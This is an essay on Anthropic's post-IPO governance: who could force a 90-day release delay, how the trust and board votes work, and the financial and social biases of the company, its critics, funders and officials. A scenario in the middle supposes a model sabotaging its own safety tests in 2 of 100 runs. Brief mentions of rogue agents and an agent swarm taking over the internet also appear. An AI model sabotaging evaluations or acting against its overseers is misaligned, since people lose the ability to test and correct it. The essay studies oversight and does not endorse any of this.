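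New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than eight minutes, so the publicity would hurt it far more than the fine.

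Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first such requirement in any state. The audits don't begin until 2028. The disclosures that California and New York require would embarrass a manager who hid an alarming result, but a manager who had sincerely talked himself into a reassuring interpretation could file an honest report and continue development.

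### If management wants a delay and investors object

Sharma suggests that a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. The test is useful for Anthropic because a delay of that length would be painful but would not threaten the company's survival.

Suppose Amodei announces in February that a finished model needs three more months of testing. If growth stops at its third-quarter rate and no existing customers leave, Anthropic forgoes about $5 billion in revenue. Anthropic can afford this, because even if all of that revenue would have been profit, it amounts to about 2% of the cash and credit the company had after the share sale.

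Investors may still be furious if Anthropic slows down. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times report, predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience. An impatient fund can sell its shares. It can also vote against the founders' three directors, but it would lose because Class A shareholders have at most 49.9% of the vote. It can't vote on the trust's four directors. If it sues, a judge will probably find that a sensible director of a public benefit corporation could make a careful decision to test a dangerous product.

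*Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) describes a Lawfare podcast on which the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the S-1. Tallarita expects costly safety decisions to bring pressure from investors. He is surely right, and investors don't need votes to exert this pressure. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. It also gives journalists a story and rivals an argument to use when recruiting. After the OpenAI crisis of 2023, Tallarita argued that unusual corporate structures could not reliably restrain the profit motive.

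Suppliers may have more leverage than shareholders. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google still had $10 billion of conditional financing to offer Anthropic after the share sale. Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the bills, and bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November. Either supplier could make a delay uncomfortable without a seat on the board. But by then Anthropic had enough cash to refuse a bad deal from either.

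Management would therefore win this dispute as long as most of the founders stayed united and tolerated the complaints. On this point, the structure works as Anthropic intended. An ordinary public company, with one vote per share and an annual election for every director, would find it much harder to hold out.

But the founders have to want the delay. The Class F share keeps investors from overruling them. It doesn't remove the incentive created by the founders' own shares or change their belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. A fall in the share price would leave founders with less to give to charity, which could discourage them from delaying even without pressure from investors. Founder control may make things worse if the founders are the ones misjudging the danger, because it takes power from people who might have replaced them. Investors are unlikely to replace founders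 for underestimating the danger, though, since they would usually want the model sooner.

### If the trust wants a delay and the founders object

Suppose the same model tried to sabotage its own safety tests in 2 of 100 runs. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that a badly designed test caused the result. The trustees have heard about the result, think this explanation is too convenient and want 90 days of further work.

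If the risk report relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the trustees can refuse to approve it. Under the RSP, management must then wait or find a different justification. If the justification is simply that the risk is acceptable, the policy doesn't require the trustees' approval, and trustees who object have to act through the board.

The trustees need four of the board's seven votes to delay a release. If the three directors elected by the founders oppose the delay, all four of the trust's appointees have to support it. Each appointee must decide what is best for the company and isn't bound to vote as the trustees wish. If each independently has an 80% chance of siding with the trustees, the chance that all four do is about 41%. With one of the four seats empty, as it was in October, the trustees could get at most a 3–3 tie, which doesn't stop a release.

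The trust could replace a director whose vote it objected to. It can act alone for three of its seats, but this takes time because the trustees have to agree, find somebody qualified and persuade that person to enter a public dispute with one of the most valuable companies in the world. For the designated seat, the nominating committee can refuse its approval and call an employee vote. Meanwhile, management could release the model in an afternoon, unless the directors had already ordered it to wait.

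If the trust did assemble a board majority, its directors could order the delay and, as a last resort, dismiss the chief executive. The founders would respond by appealing to the staff. With the employees' support, they could overrule the trust, and they could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. OpenAI's directors had the legal power they needed when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but nearly all the employees backed him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon lost their seats.

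Not all legal experts think such guardians are too weak. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do whatever it wanted, however much it damaged the company's owner, Unilever. He considers that arrangement unwise. After the board opposed selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total. However, the board did not get its way, because Unilever eventually bypassed it by selling the Israeli ice-cream business to a local company.

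Anthropic's employees might not behave like OpenAI's. Some have said openly that the company has no adequate plan for superintelligence. If the trustees could show them the two sabotaged tests and explain why they wanted 90 days, they might win the vote. But employees would be voting on a delay that could reduce the value of their own shares, and most of them would never have met the four or five trustees asking for it.

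The trust could probably secure a 90-day delay if it had four firm directors, good information and a case it could explain to the staff. It could do much less if a seat were empty and it had only a summary from management. This matters because the trustees come closer than anyone else to the disinterested judges critics want in charge. They own no stake in Anthropic and could have access to what its managers know.

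The trustees can improve their chances in a dispute before it begins. The obvious first step is to keep all four of their board seats filled, with at least one director who can interpret a disputed safety test without help from the people who want to release the model.

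## Whether outside critics are biased too

The trustees come closest to being disinterested, but many of the people who want them to act have a personal stake. Someone who has warned for twenty years that AI could kill everyone would lose a lot by finding out that it won't, perhaps including their income, many friends and their public reputation. Holden Karnofsky similarly says that ideology and personal history distort nearly everyone's views. If motivated reasoning is as common as Anthropic's critics believe, it probably affects some of them too.

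### What pause advocates have to lose

MIRI, the best-known group that wants frontier AI development halted, publishes figures about its funding. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) explains that it worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning about the dangers of AI. In 2025 it focused on a bestselling book by Nate Soares and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That December it held its first fundraiser in six years.

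MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors contributed $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The total of $16.3 million roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Most of these donors would presumably not have given if MIRI had announced that the danger from AI was small.

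MIRI's leaders also depend on it for their pay. In the mid-2020s it paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. People who dislike accusations of motivated reasoning argue that these two have a stronger financial reason to hold their views than many AI developers do. An engineer who builds models can switch to making them safe, but someone known mainly for predicting extinction may have few other job options.

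MIRI's defenders reply that its leaders could earn more by changing sides. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, and an AI developer would pay a lot for his or Yudkowsky's endorsement. One co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, thinks the claim that money influences Yudkowsky is very weak. This concession deserves some weight because Mechanize's founders have attacked the book and would profit from faster AI progress.

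Yudkowsky says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also points out that he has changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he decided that building advanced AI quickly might be dangerous, and in the early 2020s he concluded that research on making it safe would not be finished in time, which was painful for a research institute to admit. But both changes made MIRI more alarmed. Mikhail Samin thinks it suspicious that Anthropic's policies keep changing in one direction, and by that standard MIRI's record is suspicious too. Real changes in AI could explain both patterns.

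Pause advocates are probably biased less by money than by their social ties and public commitments. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* recalls an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something may distort a person's judgement more than owning shares does, and adds that this applies to AI pessimists too. On the day of Anthropic's listing, according to Nolan, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A protester who later decided that Anthropic had been right would have to tell the others. Some pause advocates have also defended their side in public for decades, whereas Spamann's law students became biased within an hour of taking a side in a class exercise.

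The same commenter still thinks it is reasonable to hold people "extra accountable" for their biases when their company's product could destroy the world. Critics can accept that they are as biased as Anthropic's staff and still argue that the company's bias is more dangerous.

### Academics, journalists, rivals and officials

Academics who study AI can build a reputation by warning of its dangers or by dismissing them. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now funds work on AI risk, said on a podcast that some of his good friends have "built a brand" around dismissing the danger. The podcast's host, Hsu, is a physicist at Michigan State University with ties to both sides. He is helping to make a documentary about the risk of extinction, and his notes for the April 2026 episode also advertise jobs paying up to $500,000 a year at Mechanize, which he describes as run by friends.

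Journalists gain readers from frightening stories, and some also rely on donors with views about AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that the news site's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that also funds many AI safety groups. The site's publisher refuses personal donations from employees of frontier developers, which removes one source of pressure, but Transformer's writers still have a reason to avoid offending Coefficient.

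Rival companies gain customers if Anthropic delays a model, and they gain recruits if its reputation suffers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs Bores. When a rival's executive calls Anthropic's caution a marketing trick, listeners should discount the claim heavily, because the executive may have as much at stake as Amodei and knows less about Anthropic's models.

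Some officials have investments that AI rules could affect. While David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, the New York Times counted more than 400 companies with ties to AI among his holdings. Sacks denied any impropriety, and the White House had granted him ethics waivers. His complaint that Anthropic's proposals amount to regulatory capture may still be right, but he isn't a neutral judge of AI rules.

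Politicians who want stricter rules can benefit from Anthropic's wealth. Transformer found that the company's employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores and three other politicians. Voters can't always see who funds political campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more open, has given political committees at least $5.5 million that came from undisclosed donors.

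### Investors who pay for the warnings

The biases discussed so far mostly give outsiders reasons to criticize Anthropic or regulation. But several of the people who fund outside criticism also helped fund Anthropic.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he explains that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer them towards safety. By then he thought this plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic hadn't signed the letter. Although he thought the company was much more safety-conscious than other developers, he doubted whether anyone should be building models like Anthropic's. He owned shares in the company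 he was criticising, which makes his criticism easier to believe.

Tallinn said on the podcast that he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the institute. But he had still invested in the company, and Hsu cited an AI-generated estimate that his stake was worth $10 billion. Hsu warned that the estimate could be totally wrong, and Tallinn did not confirm it.

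Tallinn accepts that it is fair to ask why someone so worried about AI invests in it. He answers that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, that he can give more away when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most when AI is advancing fast, which is also when his shares should be worth most. He acknowledges that having a sympathetic investor may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to become biased in Anthropic's favour.

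In April 2026 Tallinn praised Anthropic for holding back Mythos, calling the decision the first serious exception to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves. He may well be right, but his praise is in line with his financial interest, so it deserves less weight than his 2023 criticism.

Moskovitz, another early investor, has gone further to separate himself from the company. According to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. He made his $10 million gift to MIRI soon afterwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes Tallinn's money, so early backers of Anthropic supplied about 70% of MIRI's $16.3 million, yet MIRI still wants to stop what Anthropic is doing.

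Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* complains that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and contributes to its rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI has nevertheless issued three downgrades. The newsletter concedes that, because of these, SaferAI's ratings don't look merely friendly, but it still objects to the arrangement.

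These cases show that money from Anthropic's investors doesn't always make a critic lenient. But Tallinn and Moskovitz already worried about AI and chose to support people who shared that worry, and Anthropic's employees may choose to support different people.

### Waiting for Anthropic's gifts

Charities expect large donations from those employees. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI wealth could lead to $37 billion a year in new giving. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has already arranged to supply many more of the cheap mobile phones that recipients need. Most employees can't sell their shares until the lock-up ends in the spring, so the money charities are preparing for still depends on the share price.

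This matters for Anthropic's safety decisions mainly when the charity judges AI companies rather than distributing cash or mosquito nets. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's rules require such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares may still hope for donations from people who do.

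Transformer quotes a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would mostly fund charities that suited their interests. Charities that took the money might then look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". This could happen without anyone threatening a charity. If 1,000 employees each gave $100,000, and 90% of them chose a group that tests models over one that campaigns for a halt, the testers would receive $90 million and the campaigners $10 million. Even if nobody at either group changed their mind, the testers could hire nine times as many people as the campaigners, and the field as a whole would become friendlier to Anthropic.

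Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says this kind of bias already exists. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has an obvious interest in the complaint, and a grantmaker could reject PauseAI US because it thinks protests don't work. But Coefficient does have close ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky co-founded it under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and Joe Carlsmith worked there before joining Anthropic.

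Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in with METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Berger says organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and he is surely right that neither governments nor customers were offering to pay for them on this scale.

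METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which assessed Mythos's hacking ability, accepts money from large AI developers. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI have published no policy on gifts from those developers' employees.

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI companies' share prices would shrink the budget for examining them just when they needed more scrutiny. Tallinn, by contrast, expects his fortune to grow when the danger does. Which is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI progress stalled, safety work would have less money but would also be less necessary. If a frightening accident scared investors, the money would disappear when it was needed most.

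So far the prospect of gifts hasn't silenced the field. Nolan found that some prominent safety figures broke openly with Anthropic in the months before the share sale, when anyone hoping for its employees' money had the most reason not to criticise it. But organisations that soften their reports don't tell journalists about it, so press coverage will tend to feature the people who resisted.

### The company's bias and its critics' bias compared

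Amodei has far more money at stake than Anthropic's outside critics do. If Anthropic's share price moves by seven cents, his wealth changes by about as much as MIRI received from its fundraiser and the two large gifts that followed. This doesn't prove that he is more biased, since he may care less about his next billion than a campaigner does about her job. The two sides' non-financial stakes are closer, because both have friends, reputations and years of work to defend.

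Anthropic's managers and its outside critics differ more clearly in power. The managers can release a model immediately, whereas a mistaken pause advocate must first persuade a government while AI companies lobby against her and other experts explain her mistakes. Government officials also have direct power. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, an official's bias could have changed the outcome directly, so officials' investments and political ties deserve as much scrutiny as managers' shares in Anthropic.

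Anthropic has better information than most of its critics, who can't examine unreleased models as its staff can. They have to rely on published reports and may be confidently wrong about what a model can do. This is the best argument for trusting the company's judgement despite its bias. It is weaker against critics who used to work there, such as Shaya Zarkesh, and it would be weaker still if outside experts could see more, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers did when they spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. But information is useful only to people willing to draw unwelcome conclusions from it, and negotiators in Thompson and Loewenstein's research became more self-serving when they knew more.

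Neither side would suffer all the harm its mistakes caused. If pause advocates won a worldwide halt and AI turned out to be safe, patients might die waiting for treatments it could have helped to discover. The advocates would probably keep their jobs and say that the halt had prevented a disaster. If Anthropic released a model that caused a catastrophe, its leaders would suffer too, but so would billions of people with no financial stake in the company. Governments could later lift a mistaken halt, though too late for some patients, but nobody could undo an extinction. This is a reason to prefer the risk of a mistaken halt if the chance of extinction is more than negligible, which some of Anthropic's opponents in Washington deny.

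Overall, outsiders have more reason to guard against bias at Anthropic than at MIRI, mainly because Anthropic can act on its own judgement. This does not mean that MIRI's estimates of the danger are more accurate.

### Why opposite biases don't cancel out

Averaging the risk estimates of a company that wants to continue and campaigners who want it to stop works only if one estimate is too low by about as much as the other is too high. Nobody has measured either error. Suppose Anthropic puts the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe at 1% and a campaign group puts it at 50%. The midpoint is about 25%, which is much further off than Anthropic's estimate if the true figure is 3%, and much further off than the campaign group's if the true figure is 60%.

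Courts make good use of biased lawyers because a judge with no stake hears both sides and can order each side to hand over documents. In a dispute over releasing Claude, Anthropic is one of the parties, but it also makes the decision and holds most of the documents.

A biased critic also doesn't make the company neutral. Evidence that MIRI exaggerates would be a good reason to give its opinions less weight, but Amodei would still own billions of dollars in shares, and the argument that those shares could affect his judgement doesn't depend on MIRI's honesty.

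### What both sides could put in writing

Someone who makes a dated prediction risks being proved wrong, which a biased person would rather avoid. The critics' best-known prediction is the title of MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which nobody can test until it is too late. The AI Futures Project made a more testable prediction in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes AI's progress over several years in enough detail to compare with events. Tallinn, who supported it, agreed when an interviewer called it pretty accurate, though both were sympathetic. He doesn't like to give his own probability of catastrophe, for fear of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he suggested about 80% for a world in which he gave up on the problem.

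In September 2026, Amodei warned that within a year, a more capable and equally badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. This was a claim about what such a swarm could do, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong.

Both sides have been vague about what would change their minds. In 2025 thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement didn't specify how broad the consensus or how strong the support had to be. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban but hadn't signed, because he wanted to think more about the condition on public support. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely is no more precise.

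One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 wrote down events that would make them resign. These include Anthropic severely or wilfully violating its Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, or abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Only part of the list is public, and a critic asked what could count as a violation if the company can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome. Still, colleagues can hold the employee to the list, and pause advocates could write similar lists of what would make them stop campaigning.

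The worry about lenient charities is also testable. In the spring of 2026, a member of the effective altruism movement predicted that within five years Anthropic shares would fund more than 40% of the work of AI safety nonprofits. They also predicted that groups that had called for binding limits on developers would grow more slowly than the rest, and that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it found substantial money from governments or others outside the industry. They promised to admit being wrong if, by the end of the five years, more than half the field's money came from outside the industry and the field's findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.
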